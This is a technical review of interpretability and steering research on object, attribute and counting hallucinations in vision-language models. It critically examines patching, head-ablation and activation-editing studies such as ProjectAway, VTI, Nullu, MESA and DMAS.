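The 40% reduction for LLaVA is a fall in its hallucination rate from 5.0% to 3.0%. Liu and colleagues report a 20% rate for another model that gave 10 wrong "Yes" answers and 40 right "No" answers, so the rate is the share of questions about absent objects that a model answers wrongly. Of the 400 test questions, 200 were about absent objects, so LLaVA went from 10 hallucinations to 6.

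The 95% confidence intervals overlap widely, at 2.7 to 9.0% before suppression and 1.4 to 6.4% after. Comparing the answers question by question is fairer because both runs used the same questions. At best, suppression corrected four answers and spoiled none, and four changes would all go in the same direction by chance one time in eight. The results also changed unevenly as Liu and colleagues suppressed more components, with 13 hallucinations for the top three or five, 6 for the top eight or ten, and 8 for the top fifteen. LLaVA's fall is therefore very weak evidence that suppression works, whereas Llama's, from 46 to 11, is far too large to be chance.

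The results for Qwen3-VL, Llama and InternVL3-8B probably include the 100 questions used to choose the scaling factor. Liu and colleagues say that they tested on 400 questions, but the percentages for these models correspond to whole numbers of answers only if there were 500. For example, 8.4% of 250 (half of 500) is 21, while 8.4% of 200 (half of 400) is 16.8. Including the extra questions shouldn't have inflated the results much, because there were only four factors to choose from.

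LLaVA's baseline hallucination rate of 5.0% also needs explaining, because Liu and colleagues report a rate of 13.4% on the 1,000 questions they used to find the components. The gap is about four standard errors, too large for chance. The 13.4% most likely counts all wrong answers, including misses. LLaVA's total error rate in the final test was 11.5%, and for all five models the rate on the 1,000 questions is within 2 percentage points of the total error rate. Llama's rate on those questions was 15.9%, which is close to its total error rate of 15.2% and below its hallucination rate of 18.4%.

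If this is right, the "hallucinated" answers used to select the components included misses, where the model failed to detect an object that was there. Misses made up 36 of LLaVA's 46 errors in the final test, so its hallucination pathway may largely reflect them. That misses were included is still an inference, because Liu and colleagues describe the group as wrong "Yes" answers about absent objects. They could settle the question by repeating the selection with only wrong "Yes" answers in that group.

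### Relations, attributes and false premises

Liu and colleagues also tested the models on AMBER, using the same components and scaling factors. Relation errors fell by 36 to 47% in Qwen3-VL, InternVL3-8B and Llama, but by 6% in LLaVA and not at all in InternVL3-14B. Attribute errors fell by 23% in Llama and 17% in InternVL3-8B and barely changed in the other three. They conclude that object hallucinations share more of their mechanism with relation errors than with attribute errors.

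That may be true of Qwen3-VL, whose relation errors fell by 16.5 points while its attribute errors stayed the same. But in Llama, attribute errors fell more than relation errors (9.5 points against 6.5). The right answer to every AMBER question in this test was "No", so any general shift towards "No" would look like transfer. Differences between error types could then mean only that the models gave some wrong answers higher probability than others.

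When the wording of a question causes errors, the heads responsible seem to affect a wider range of errors. Jiang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence for Attention Head Imbalance in Modality Conflict Hallucination*, used questions with a false premise, like some of those in HaloQuest. They kept the photograph the same and copied the output of one head at a time from a run with a neutral question. In each of five models, some heads made the model more likely to accept the premise and others made it less likely. Zeroing the heads that most increased acceptance reduced object hallucinations from 86% to 66% in LLaVA and from 29% to 23% in Qwen2.5-VL-7B, while zeroing random heads changed little. Zeroing the same heads also lowered attribute errors by 7 to 32 points and relation errors by 3 to 20. This is plausible, since a head that makes the model accept a question's premise could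 do so whatever the question is about.

### Models with discrete image codes

Models that convert an image into codes from a fixed list often answer yes-or-no questions overwhelmingly one way. On POPE, VILA-U answers "Yes" 81% of the time, Liquid 78%, Chameleon 22% and Lumina-mGPT less than 0.1%. In *Where Hallucinations Live*, Hegde, Liu and colleagues (2026) looked for a common cause in the first layers.

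They compared 25 models' activations for clean images with those for noisy or swapped ones. A model counted as having the suspected mechanism if its activations diverged within the first eight layers and still differed in later ones, its last prompt position attended enough to the image early on, and noise changed most of its image codes. Five released models passed, namely the four above and Anole, a version of Chameleon. Emu3 and Show-o, which also use discrete codes, did not. Moving the divergence threshold from 0.40 to 0.35 or 0.45 changes which models pass. Divergence shows only that the early layers respond to the corruption, not that they cause hallucination.

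To get stronger evidence, Hegde and colleagues tried to induce the effect in LLaVA-1.6. They froze the vision encoder and the language model and trained two new connectors on the same 50,000 captions for 2,000 steps. One was a linear layer whose output was rounded to the nearest of 16,384 codes, and the other was an ordinary two-layer MLP.

| LLaVA-1.6 on POPE | Connector with codes | MLP connector |
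|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 53.0% | 50.1% |
| "Yes" answers | 85.5% | 13.7% |
| "Yes" answers without layer 0's attention | 14.1% | 8.7% |

The version with codes met all three criteria and the MLP version did not. Hegde and colleagues conclude that the discrete codes are responsible.

The accuracies make this explanation of hallucination hard to accept. The original LLaVA-1.6 scored 86%, while both new versions scored close to chance, so they could not reliably tell whether an object was there. The experiment shows that the connector with codes changed the answer such a model gives by default, and that this default depended on the first attention sublayer. One connector is also linear while the other has two layers, so a linear connector without codes would be a better control.

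The effect also varied with the size of the code list. Removing layer 0's attention hardly changed the share of "Yes" answers with 1,024 codes, but raised it by 13 points with 4,096. Hegde and colleagues have no explanation for the reversal. The trained version with 16,384 codes used only 82 of them, which may be why it learned so little about the images.

### Removing the first attention sublayer from VILA-U

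VILA-U provides better evidence because it can describe images. Setting the attention output to zero at layer 0 raised its accuracy on POPE from 61.9% to 66.1%, and at layer 1 to 73.5%. The same change lowered accuracy by 10.7 points at layer 2 and 4.5 points at layer 4, and had no effect at layers 8 and 16. So the benefit is specific to the first two layers. But VILA-U answers "Yes" far too often, so a push towards "No" can correct many of its answers. DoLa, a decoding method that contrasts the logits of late and early layers, reached 79.4%.

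Removing layer 0's attention helped few other models. Liquid and Anole stopped producing usable text, and Qwen2.5-VL, which has no discrete codes, lost 34 points of accuracy. LLaVA-1.6 lost less than one point.

Removing layer 0's attention reduced the share of hallucinated object mentions (CHAIRᵢ) in VILA-U's captions of 500 COCO photographs from 10.3% to 7.1%. The share was 9.9% with the decoding method DoLa and 10.7% with VCD, another decoding method. However, removing the attention also shortened the average caption from 158 words to 78 and lowered recall from 58.5% to 51.6%.

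To control for length, Hegde and colleagues cut each original caption to the length of the new one. This alone lowered CHAIRᵢ to 9.5%, so the ablation itself accounts for 2.4 of the 3.2 points. They give a confidence interval only for the full difference, from 0.8 to 5.4 points. An interval of the same width around 2.4 would barely exclude zero. Matching recall instead of length would be a stricter test, as Lee's study of preference-trained models showed.

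The number of hallucinated mentions fell from 310 to 192, and about a quarter of that drop came from the word "orange", which fell from 41 to 11. CHAIR counts the colour as the fruit, so many of these mentions may not have been hallucinations. Without "orange", CHAIRᵢ would fall by about 2.3 points instead of 3.2, before any correction for length. Hallucinated mentions of dining tables rose from 20 to 43. The ablation probably reduces hallucination in VILA-U's captions, but not by much.

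The same ablation on a LLaVA version with 65,536 codes lowered CHAIRᵢ from 52.5% to 42.7%. The interval for that change runs from a 30-point fall to an 11-point rise. Even before the ablation, the captions mentioned only about a tenth of the real objects.

DoLa does well on POPE's yes-or-no questions but poorly on captions. Most patching studies also use yes-or-no questions, so their findings may not apply to captions either. *Intervene-All-Paths* (Qian, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) traces hallucinations to several interacting routes (image to question, image to answer, and text to text) and finds that the routes involved vary with the format of the question and answer. A component that matters for "Is there a fork?" may therefore matter less when the model invents a fork in a description. Researchers can test this by patching at the position just before the invented word and comparing the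 logit of "fork" with that of an object that is really on the counter.

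## Tracing conflicts between the image and prior knowledge

A photograph of a blue banana is easier to study than a hallucinated object. The image supports "blue" and the language prior supports "yellow", and each answer has its own logit that researchers can follow through the layers. When a model reports a fork that isn't on the counter, there is no competing object to follow. If the model says the banana is yellow, it may have failed to represent the blue in its activations, or it may have represented the blue but failed to use it. Veikherman and colleagues call these visual-representation and visual-utilization failures, respectively.

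### How often the prior wins

Golovanevsky, Rudman and colleagues built Visual CounterFact, the dataset that most of this work uses, for *Pixels Versus Priors* (2025). They started with pictures of objects that have a well-known colour, each on a white background, and changed the object's hue while keeping its texture and shading. They then asked three models either "What color is this banana?" or "What color are most bananas?"

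| Accuracy on colours | "This", usual colour shown | "This", altered colour shown | "Most", usual colour shown | "Most", altered colour shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-Next-7B | 82.1% | 81.7% | 84.2% | 37.9% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 85.2% | 83.7% | 87.1% | 47.5% |
| Janus-Pro-7B | 86.8% | 82.6% | 84.5% | 43.3% |

When the models were asked the colour of the banana in the picture, recolouring it lowered accuracy by at most 4.2 points, and the remaining errors were typically between similar shades, such as gold and orange. When they were asked the colour of most bananas, accuracy fell by 40 to 46 points, because they often gave the colour in the picture. The image therefore overrides the prior far more often than the reverse, and these models rarely call a blue banana yellow. These results are a limited guide to the case of the missing fork, because a recoloured object dominates the picture,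 whereas a missing fork leaves nothing to detect.

### Whether the model represented the blue

Nooralahzadeh, Rohanian and colleagues (2026), in *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness*, studied the rare mistake in ten models of up to 72 billion parameters, using 493 recoloured objects. They applied the logit lens at the last position of the prompt after every layer and took the highest logit among six written forms of each colour. They call the first layer where the altered colour overtakes the usual one and stays ahead the multimodal arbitration crossover, or MAC layer. Its average depth ranged across models from 36% to 71% of the way through the network. This depth was a poor predictor of how often the altered colour finished ahead. LLaVA-OneVision crossed over at 60% and finished with the altered colour ahead in 96% of the photographs, while InternVL2-8B crossed over at 66% and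 did so in only 58%.

They then compared the photographs where "blue" scored higher than "yellow" after the last layer with those where "yellow" scored higher. If the failures were perceptual, the activations for a blue and a yellow banana should differ less in the second group. The differences were about the same size in both groups, with a ratio between the groups of 0.81 to 1.20. Probes could also identify the colour a tenth of the way through every probed model, with an AUC above 0.86, and were about equally confident in both groups. This is better evidence than a probe on ordinary photographs can give, because here the association between bananas and yellow would push the probe towards the wrong answer.

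The grouping is less convincing. By this measure, InternVL2-8B failed on 212 of the 493 photographs, or 43%. But in a later test on 293 of them, the unmodified model gave the right colour 83.6% of the time, so many of the supposed failures must have been correct answers. In InternVL2 and LLaVA-Next, the colour word ranked only 69th to 559th at the position Nooralahzadeh and colleagues examined, so the models were probably about to start with another word, such as "The". Comparing "blue" with "yellow" at that position is weak evidence of which colour they named later. LLaVA-OneVision had only 22 failures, which leaves little to analyse.

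Nooralahzadeh and colleagues also report that the final gap between the two logits predicts a model's success rate, with a rank correlation of 0.85 across seven models. But they defined success by the sign of that same gap, so a strong correlation was almost guaranteed.

A similar argument about POPE is weaker still. Zhang (2026), in *Encoded but Disconnected*, found that the logit lens ranked the right answer first in at least one middle layer for 68 to 91% of three models' errors. But this happened for at least 95% of the wrong "No" answers and under 5% of the wrong "Yes" answers. Middle layers that favour "yes" whatever the image shows would produce the same pattern.

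Zhang then copied activations from correctly answered questions into the failed runs, which corrected at most one in 50 at any layer and position. Zhang concludes that the middle-layer signal does not affect the answer. But these were yes-or-no questions, and each failed run received activations from a question with the opposite right answer. The model had therefore given the same answer in both runs, so copying the activations would be unlikely to correct the error even if the signal mattered.

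### Replacing the image tokens

To test for causes, Nooralahzadeh and colleagues ran nine of their models on the blue and the yellow banana with the same question. They copied activations from the yellow run into the blue run at a layer chosen from the crossover analysis, then counted how many of 100 answers changed from the altered colour to the usual one:

| Model | All positions copied | Image tokens only | Text tokens only |
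|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 78 | 77 | 1 |
| LLaVA-Next-7B | 60 | 58 | 0 |
| InternVL2-8B | 63 | 51 | 1 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 82 | 57 | 0 |
| InternVL2-26B | 72 | 72 | 2 |
| Qwen2-VL-72B | 84 | 84 | 0 |

Copying only the last position flipped 0 to 1% of answers and left 90 to 98% of outputs unchanged.

The first column can't show that the crossover layer is special. When every position at a layer comes from the yellow run, the rest of the computation for the first answer token is the same as in that run, whichever layer it is. The informative comparison is between image and text tokens. At these layers the colour is still available at the image positions, and later attention heads can read it from there even if the last position has been overwritten.

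Text tokens may still contain some of the colour information. In Qwen2-VL-7B, copying the image tokens alone flipped 57 answers, and copying the text tokens as well flipped 25 more. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues attribute the full recovery from image tokens alone in larger models to scale. Depth could also explain it, since more of the colour information would have had time to move into the text positions by a later layer. Of the models they patched, the two with incomplete recovery have the latest crossovers, at 66% and 71% depth, while their larger versions cross over at 37% and 57%.

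They also conclude that patching the last token, the usual method for text-only models, fails for vision-language models. That conclusion is too general, because copying the last position's residual stream after the final layer replaces the prediction completely, so the method must start working at some layer.

The model answers "yellow" because the copied activations come from a photograph of a yellow banana. This also explains why none of the 900 patched runs changed in the other direction. The experiment therefore does not show that prior knowledge overrode the blue in the image. A direct test would start from blue bananas that the model calls yellow and look for components whose removal makes it answer "blue".

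Nooralahzadeh and colleagues tried to correct such answers in three models. They averaged the difference between activations for recoloured and ordinary objects and added the average at every position. In a second version, they adjusted 100 features of a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites an activation as a few active features from a large dictionary. At the best of five layers, accuracy rose by 1.4 to 3.8 points. The largest gain, in InternVL2-8B, came from correcting 14 answers and making 3 correct ones wrong. Early layers worked best, and in InternVL2 neither method raised accuracy by more than 0.3 points at layer 26.

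The right answer in this test was always an unusual colour, and the added direction points from usual colours to unusual ones. A general push towards unlikely colours could therefore be mistaken for better use of the image. Repeating the test with ordinary yellow bananas would show whether the steered model starts calling them blue.

### Changing the question instead of the image

In *Vision-Default, Prior-Override*, Lietzow, Bitterman and colleagues (2026) kept the blue banana in both runs but asked "What color is this banana here?" in one and "What color is a banana usually?" in the other. They used only photographs for which the model answered "blue" to the first question and "yellow" to the second, which left 73 to 212 of 467, depending on the model. They then copied activations at the last position from each run into the other.

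In this design, the last position matters a great deal. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which has 28 layers, copying the residual stream at that position from the "here" run into the "usually" run flipped half the answers by layer 18. Copying in the other direction did not flip half until layer 21.

The two studies are compatible because their runs differ in different places. When the picture changes, the difference starts at the image tokens and reaches the last position later. When the question changes, the picture stays the same, and in Qwen2.5-VL and LLaVA-NeXT the image tokens can't attend to the question. Their activations are therefore identical in both runs, and copying them would have no effect. The runs differ only in the word "here" or "usually", and that information has to pass through the text tokens to reach the last position. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues' design finds where the model holds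 the colour it was shown, and Lietzow and colleagues' finds where it selects between that colour and the remembered one.

Lietzow and colleagues also patched single heads and selected those whose effects lay more than two standard deviations from the average. This gave 2.5 to 4.8% of the heads, mostly in the second half of the network. They stress how few that is, but the rule largely determines the number, since about 4.6% of a normal distribution lies that far out. Removing the heads is a better test. They set to zero the outputs of the selected heads that carried the answer from one run to the other, between 8 and 24 per model, and counted changed answers. As a check, they repeated the whole search with the question fixed and the picture changed:

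| Answers changed by removing the heads | Found by changing the question: "usually" | Found by changing the question: "here" | Found by changing the image: "usually" | Found by changing the image: "here" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 84.9% | 1.4% | 1.4% | 40.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 68.4% | 2.4% | 0.5% | 9.0% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 75.0% | 7.5% | 3.8% | 32.1% |
| PaliGemma 3B | 95.9% | 0.8% | 35.7% | 17.4% |
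| PaliGemma 10B | 88.7% | 1.7% | 25.7% | 1.8% |

Lietzow and colleagues conclude from the first two columns that the model answers from the image by default and that a few heads have to inject the prior. The heads are clearly necessary for answering "yellow". But they may be necessary because they carry the word "usually" to the last position, and without it the model would naturally describe the picture. Lietzow and colleagues acknowledge that their contrast doesn't separate these two explanations, and they propose testing each question with each picture to do so.

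The researchers read the check as also supporting the conclusion that answers from the image are harder to disrupt, because removing its heads never changed more than 40.6% of the "here" answers. But in the Qwen and LLaVA models the asymmetry reverses, and removing these heads disrupts "here" answers much more than "usually" answers. How the researchers selected the heads partly determines which answers depend on them.

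The heads are not specific to colour. On 42 strange images from another benchmark, such as a snowplow clearing sand, the same search found 66 of the 74 heads again. Removing the heads it found changed 38 to 59% of the answers based on prior knowledge and 4 to 14% of those based on the image, though each model had only 17 to 33 usable images.

In the Qwen and LLaVA models, the heads attend less to the image when the question says "usually". In PaliGemma, their attention barely shifts, but the information they pass on changes. A single head in PaliGemma 3B changes 58.7% of the "usually" answers, while no single head in Qwen2.5-VL-7B changes more than 9.4%.

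### Prompts that state something false

A user's prompt can also contradict the image. In *Mechanisms of Prompt-Induced Hallucination in Vision-Language Models*, Rudman, Golovanevsky and colleagues (2026) first asked a model how many objects each picture contained and kept the pictures for which it answered correctly. They then put a wrong count in the prompt, for example by asking the model to describe the four waterlilies in a picture of three. If the model accepts the wrong count, its earlier answer shows, without a probe, that it failed to use information it had.

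With two to four objects, the models usually gave the true count and repeated the prompt's false count in roughly 20 to 40% of cases. With more objects, they repeated the false count up to 80 or 90% of the time, and one model described fifty-nine cats in a picture of nine. But the models also gave the true count a lower probability in crowded pictures, even without a false prompt. Weaker perception may therefore make the models more likely to repeat the prompt's number, and it is not always clear whether a model failed to perceive the count or failed to use what it perceived.

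To find the heads responsible, Rudman and colleagues replaced each head's output at every position with its average over positions. They ranked the heads by how often this restored the true count, then removed the best three or ten together:

| | LLaVA-OneVision-7B | Qwen2-VL-7B | Janus-Pro-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads removed | 10 | 3 | 10 |
| Repeats the false count | 42.6% → 1.4% | 56.5% → 3.2% | 64.1% → 10.2% |
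| Repeats it with random heads removed | 37.8% | 54.6% | 58.3% |
| Gives the true count | 45.7% → 77.8% | 37.7% → 70.7% | 30.5% → 70.9% |
| Accepts a false colour | 99.0% → 4.8% | 79.7% → 20.3% | 85.2% → 44.6% |

The effects are large, and the random heads used for comparison came from the same layers. The last row is the strongest evidence because Rudman and colleagues chose the heads using a counting task, then tested them on prompts such as "Describe the purple banana". Accuracy on POPE stayed the same or rose by a point.

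The most important head in all three models is in layer 0, where words have barely interacted. Removing it might stop the model from copying the false number, as Rudman and colleagues believe, or it might stop the model from reading the number properly. Two results fit the second explanation. The share of answers with neither the false nor the true count rose from 5–12% to 19–26%, and answers written with digits, as in the prompt, almost disappeared. The models could still repeat a sentence on request, but that sentence contained no number. Asking them to repeat a number with the heads removed would help distinguish the two explanations.

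LLaVA-OneVision and Qwen2-VL were both built from the language model Qwen2, and they share five of their ten highest-ranked heads, including the top two. This much overlap among 784 heads is very unlikely to be chance, so the mechanism probably existed before the vision training. Removing ten heads works best in LLaVA-OneVision and also improves its ordinary counting by 4 points, but in Qwen2-VL, removing ten heads instead of three cuts the rate of restored counts from 67% to 3%. The top head in LLaVA-OneVision attends mainly to nearby text. Janus-Pro's top head attends mainly to the image, so its attention map would not have shown that it promotes the prompt's claim.

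### Edits to objects, attributes and relations

The banana example covers only an attribute. Wang, Hu and Jiang (2025) also edited objects and relations in *V-SEAM*, using yes-or-no questions about everyday photographs. They had GPT-4o change one concept in the question, such as "red" to "green", then used segmentation and inpainting tools to repaint only the matching region of the image. They inspected the edits and discarded about 10%. For patching, they kept only cases where the edit changed the model's answer, so the patching results describe only how a model uses an image successfully.

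LLaVA-1.5-7B and InstructBLIP-7B combined information about objects from the image and the question around layers 5 to 10, and information about attributes and relations around layers 9 to 15. A layer chosen using recoloured bananas, which test an attribute, may therefore be too late for a question about an object, such as the fork.

They also replaced single heads with the average of the other heads in the layer. The heads that supported right answers mostly differed between objects, attributes and relations. Those that supported wrong answers overlapped more, and in LLaVA the same three heads, in layers 29 to 31, did so in all three categories. Strengthening the helpful heads and weakening the harmful ones raised LLaVA's average accuracy from 84.7% to 89.5%, but they measured this on the same questions they had used to choose the heads.

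The gain was smaller on POPE, where LLaVA's accuracy on the adversarial split rose from 83.5% to 84.3%. Recall rose from 76.7% to 79.5%, but these figures imply that the hallucination rate also rose, from 9.7% to 10.9%. On these questions, the intervention mainly made the model answer "Yes" more often.

### When the output is a movement

Vision-language-action models attach a network that produces robot movements to a vision-language model. Wulff and Cangelosi studied two of them, π0.5 and Nvidia's GR00T N1.7, in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026). They kept the camera images the same and changed the instruction, then patched the layers that generate the movement.

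Reversing a direction, such as "left plate" to "right plate", had some of the largest effects. Naming an object absent from the scene had little effect, and in GR00T it had almost the same effect as using a synonym. As in the banana results, the scene seems to outweigh the words. But both models had been fine-tuned on the benchmark, which has only ten tasks, so they may have learned to recognise the task from the scene.

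Wulff and Cangelosi estimated most effects with gradients and checked a subset by patching. The results of the two methods had a correlation of 0.95 for GR00T but only 0.09 for π0.5. For reversed directions in π0.5, the gradient estimates had the wrong sign.

Error was measured as the distance from a recorded demonstration of the original task. This shows that a word influences the movement, but not that the robot follows the instruction. If the altered instruction says "right plate" and the robot correctly reaches for the right plate, that counts as an error.

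## Steering and editing activations to reduce hallucination

Halving the output of whole components, as in the patching studies, changes everything those components contribute. A finer intervention changes activations along a single direction. Suppose a direction in the 4,096-dimensional residual stream of LLaVA-1.5-7B separates runs where the model hallucinates a fork from runs where it doesn't. Shifting the activations slightly along that direction might prevent the hallucination without changing the rest of the caption.

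The researcher first finds a steering direction, usually from a contrast such as the average activation for truthful captions minus the average for captions with invented objects. The researcher then chooses which layers and tokens to change. Some methods edit the image tokens at one layer, while others edit every generated word at all layers. The researcher also sets the strength of the edit and decides when to apply it. Early methods intervene at every step, but several newer ones first check whether the next word seems likely to be a hallucination.

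### Adding a vector and projecting one out

For an activation *h*, a direction *d* and a strength *α*, the two basic edits are:

adding: *h*′ = *h* + *α* *d*

projecting out: *h*′ = *h* − *α* (*h* · *d* / ‖*d*‖²) *d*

Adding moves every activation by the same amount. Projecting out changes an activation in proportion to how much of *d* it already contains.

If an image token is (3, 4) and the object vector is (1, 0), their dot product is 3. Projecting out the object vector at strength 1 gives (0, 4), which has no component along the object's direction. Subtracting three times the object vector gives the same result for this token. But the same subtraction would turn a token (0, 4), which has no such component to begin with, into (−3, 4), while projection would leave it unchanged.

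Above strength 1, projection reverses the component instead of only removing it. At 3.5, the first number becomes 3 − 3.5 × 3 = −7.5, and the token becomes (−7.5, 4). In general, an edit of strength *α* multiplies the component by 1 − *α*, which is −2.5 here. The edited token points away from the object more strongly than the original pointed towards it, and its length has grown from 5 to 8.5.

### ProjectAway

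The strength of 3.5 comes from ProjectAway, a method by Jiang and colleagues, who also introduced the internal-confidence score. They use this strength for LLaVA-1.5-7B and describe the method as erasing an object, but at 3.5 it reverses the object's component instead of removing it. The object vector is the layer-21 activation of the last token in the object's name, which they pass through the language model. They then apply the projection at layer 19 to each image token unless its dot product with the vector is negative. For InstructBLIP, they take the vector from layer 2 and edit at layer 1 with a strength of 1.5, which multiplies the component by −0.5. They chose these settings on 500 training photographs, rejecting any settings that lost real objects.

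They tested the edit in two ways. First, they used COCO's annotations to identify the hallucinated objects in 5,000 captions, and edited out only those. This shows what the edit can do with perfect detection, which isn't available in practice. Second, on 500 different photographs, they edited out every mentioned object whose internal confidence was below 10% for LLaVA or 20% for InstructBLIP.

| Objects chosen by | Model | CHAIRₛ | CHAIRᵢ | Hallucinated objects |
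|---|---|---|---|---|
| True labels | InstructBLIP | 54.1% → 33.2% | 15.0% → 8.9% | 4,545 → 2,672 |
| True labels | LLaVA-1.5 | 51.1% → 35.5% | 14.6% → 11.2% | 4,372 → 3,348 |
| Model's own confidence | InstructBLIP | 53.4% → 43.8% | 14.6% → 12.5% | 564 → 419 |
| Model's own confidence | LLaVA-1.5 | 52.4% → 42.0% | 15.0% → 12.2% | 583 → 444 |

The published table for the second test seems to have its two CHAIR headings swapped, so the figures above use the heading order from the first test.

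With true labels, the number of real objects in LLaVA's captions hardly changed (15,053 before and 15,061 after), so the captions did not improve by leaving out real objects. The edit removed 72.8% of the hallucinated objects it targeted, but the total number of hallucinated objects fell by only 23%. The new captions must therefore contain about 2,160 hallucinated objects that the old ones did not, equal to about two thirds of those removed. For InstructBLIP, the same calculation gives about 1,500, or a little under half of those removed.

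This turnover makes another of their findings harder to interpret. When they edited out one object at a time, 86.0% of LLaVA's hallucinated objects disappeared from its captions, but only 6.9% of its real ones did. Jiang and colleagues infer that hallucinated objects are only weakly present in the image tokens. They may be right, but the model writes a new caption after any edit, and a doubtful detail near the end may disappear regardless of which object was edited out. Projecting out an unrelated object, such as a giraffe, at the same strength would show how many hallucinations disappear even when they aren't the target.

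The second test is closer to real use. ProjectAway, which used beam search, produced 26% fewer hallucinated objects than beam search alone for InstructBLIP and 24% fewer for LLaVA. The reductions were 18% and 17% compared with greedy decoding alone, which produced fewer hallucinated objects than beam search.

Jiang and colleagues also report recall for two newer models. CHAIRₛ fell from 23.8% to 17.2% in LLaVA-NeXT-7B and from 9.2% to 6.6% in Cambrian-1-8B, while recall stayed at 63.12% and 53.28%. Lee's work on early stopping is a reason to compare hallucination rates at equal recall, and by that standard these results are good. However, it is odd that each model's recall was identical to two decimal places before and after the edit, since the edit changed the captions.

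### Fixed directions: VTI and Nullu

Unlike ProjectAway, which needs a vector for each object, Visual and Textual Intervention (VTI) computes its directions once, from 50 examples, and uses them for every image. Liu, Ye and colleagues (2024) developed it in *Reducing Hallucinations in Vision-Language Models via Latent Space Steering* after noticing that about 15% of the vision encoder's features vary a lot when they added noise to the image. Averaging the features over many noisy copies of the image reduced hallucination, while noise alone increased it. Averaging takes many runs per image, so they looked for a vector with a similar effect.

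To find the visual direction, the method masks random patches of each image, averages the encoder's activations over several masked copies, and subtracts the activations for the original image. To find the textual direction, it pairs a correct caption with a version into which a GPT model has inserted hallucinations, and subtracts the activation after the altered caption from the activation after the correct one. In both cases it keeps only the first principal component of the differences, which discards much of what is specific to single images. It then adds the visual vector at every layer and position of the vision encoder, and the textual vector at every layer of the language model, each with its own strength.

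VTI raised average accuracy on POPE from 79.8% to 86.5% for LLaVA-1.5, from 76.3% to 81.8% for InstructBLIP, and from 83.5% to 85.2% for Qwen-VL.

Nullu, which Yang and colleagues published in 2025, changes the weights instead. It also contrasts truthful with hallucinated captions, but it keeps several leading directions per layer, as the columns of a matrix *P*, and projects them out of MLP weights *W*:

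*W*′ = (*I* − *P* *P*ᵀ) *W*

For any input *x*, the edited weights give *Wx* − *PP*ᵀ*Wx*, which is the ordinary output with those directions projected out at strength 1. The residual stream can still contain them, because attention sublayers also write to it. The edit happens once, so the model needs no hooks and runs at normal speed.

*HulluEdit* (Lin, Fang and colleagues, 2026) includes Nullu in a comparison on captions of at most 64 tokens. Nullu lowered CHAIRₛ from 20.4% to 15.2% in LLaVA-1.5, from 32.4% to 21.4% in MiniGPT-4, and from 22.9% to 15.6% in mPLUG-Owl2.

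### Shorter captions and rarer words

In *Mitigating Entangled Steering in Large Vision-Language Models for Hallucination Reduction*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue that both methods lower hallucination scores partly by changing how the model writes. They tested both on 1,000 COCO photographs with greedy decoding and a 512-token limit. The last row shows results for their own method, MESA.

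| LLaVA-1.5 | CHAIRₛ | CHAIRᵢ | Recall | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 48.8% | 13.4% | 77.7% | 98.7 |
| VTI | 40.7% | 12.0% | 75.1% | 80.3 |
| Nullu | 44.8% | 13.0% | 75.1% | 97.8 |
| MESA | 31.0% | 8.6% | 75.8% | 93.5 |

VTI's captions were 19% shorter. To find out why, Zhang and colleagues made the model follow a fixed caption and measured how far the end-of-text token's logit was below the highest logit among the other tokens at each step. VTI narrowed this gap throughout the caption, so the model tends to stop earlier. Lee's early-stopping control does the same thing deliberately.

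This explains the shorter captions well. Zhang and colleagues go further and conclude that VTI works by stopping early rather than by correcting errors, but they did not measure how much of the improvement comes from early stopping. Measuring this would require running the original LLaVA and stopping it early enough to lower its recall to 75.1%.

Nullu kept captions the same length but made the model use rare words more often and common words less. Zhang and colleagues consider this a risk because unusual words can be too specific. The change could also distort the CHAIR score, which counts only the names and synonyms of 80 categories. A model that replaces a listed word with an unlisted one lowers its hallucination count whether or not the new word is right. Nullu reduced CHAIRₛ by only 8% of its original value on these long captions, compared with 25% on the short ones.

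### MESA

VTI makes its contrast by masking part of an image. Zhang and colleagues argue that this changes much more than the tendency to hallucinate, so the resulting direction also affects response length and word choice. For MESA, they instead train a small network to disturb the image tokens in a more controlled way.

Zhang and colleagues first record the model's logits for ordinary photographs and for degraded versions, which are noisy, masked, blurred, cut up and rearranged, or missing. A two-layer network then learns a bounded change to each image token. One loss pulls the probabilities of the model's 50 most probable tokens towards their values for the degraded photographs. The other keeps probabilities close to the original ones, but leaves out the top five or so tokens, where the researchers expect hallucinations to arise. They subtract the activations produced by the changed image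 tokens from the ordinary ones at each layer and take the first principal component as the steering vector. During generation, they add this vector to the generated tokens at all layers with a strength of 1.4.

MESA's results are convincing on Qwen-VL, where CHAIRₛ fell from 38.7% to 29.0% and CHAIRᵢ from 14.3% to 8.2%, while recall stayed at 72.7% and the captions became slightly longer. The CHAIR scores fell further on LLaVA-1.5, but recall also fell by 1.9 points. When LLaVA sampled its answers instead of decoding greedily, MESA shortened the captions by 9 to 10% and reduced recall by as much as 4.2 points, so it does not fully solve the problem it was designed to address.

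It is less clear whether MESA works for the reason given. Training the network with only the loss that imitates degraded photographs gave a CHAIRₛ of 46.4%, barely below the unmodified model's 48.8%. Using only the loss that preserves the original probabilities gave 41.6%. If the method depended on isolating a hallucination direction, the first version should have done better than the second. Part of the effect may come from something less specific, and a random vector of the same length would be a useful comparison. Both tested models date from 2023.

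### DMAS: a vector for each type of question

VTI adds the same vectors whatever the user asks, while DMAS chooses a vector based on the question. In *Dynamic Multimodal Activation Steering for Hallucination Mitigation in Large Vision-Language Models*, Yin, Chen and colleagues (2026) divide the questions of two benchmarks, AMBER and SEED, into four clusters by meaning. They run the model on each question with the right answer appended and again with a wrong answer, and record how every attention head's output at the last token differs between the two runs. They average these differences within each cluster and clean up the averages with principal component analysis, which gives one "truthfulness" vector per cluster. At run time, DMAS compares the user's question with the four clusters and uses the vector of the closest one.

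DMAS also has a visual vector, which is the same for all inputs and comes from contrasting two runs of the model. In one run, the model receives a photograph and a sentence naming the objects that an object detector found in it. In the other, it receives a noisy photograph and a sentence naming other objects. DMAS adds both vectors only to the heads where the differences are largest.

The choice of vector depends on the text alone. In a CHAIR test, every photograph comes with the same request for a description and so gets the same truthfulness vector. The captioning results therefore don't show whether choosing vectors dynamically helps. Better evidence comes from MME, where Yin and colleagues merged the four vectors into one and found smaller gains on questions about existence, counts, positions and colours.

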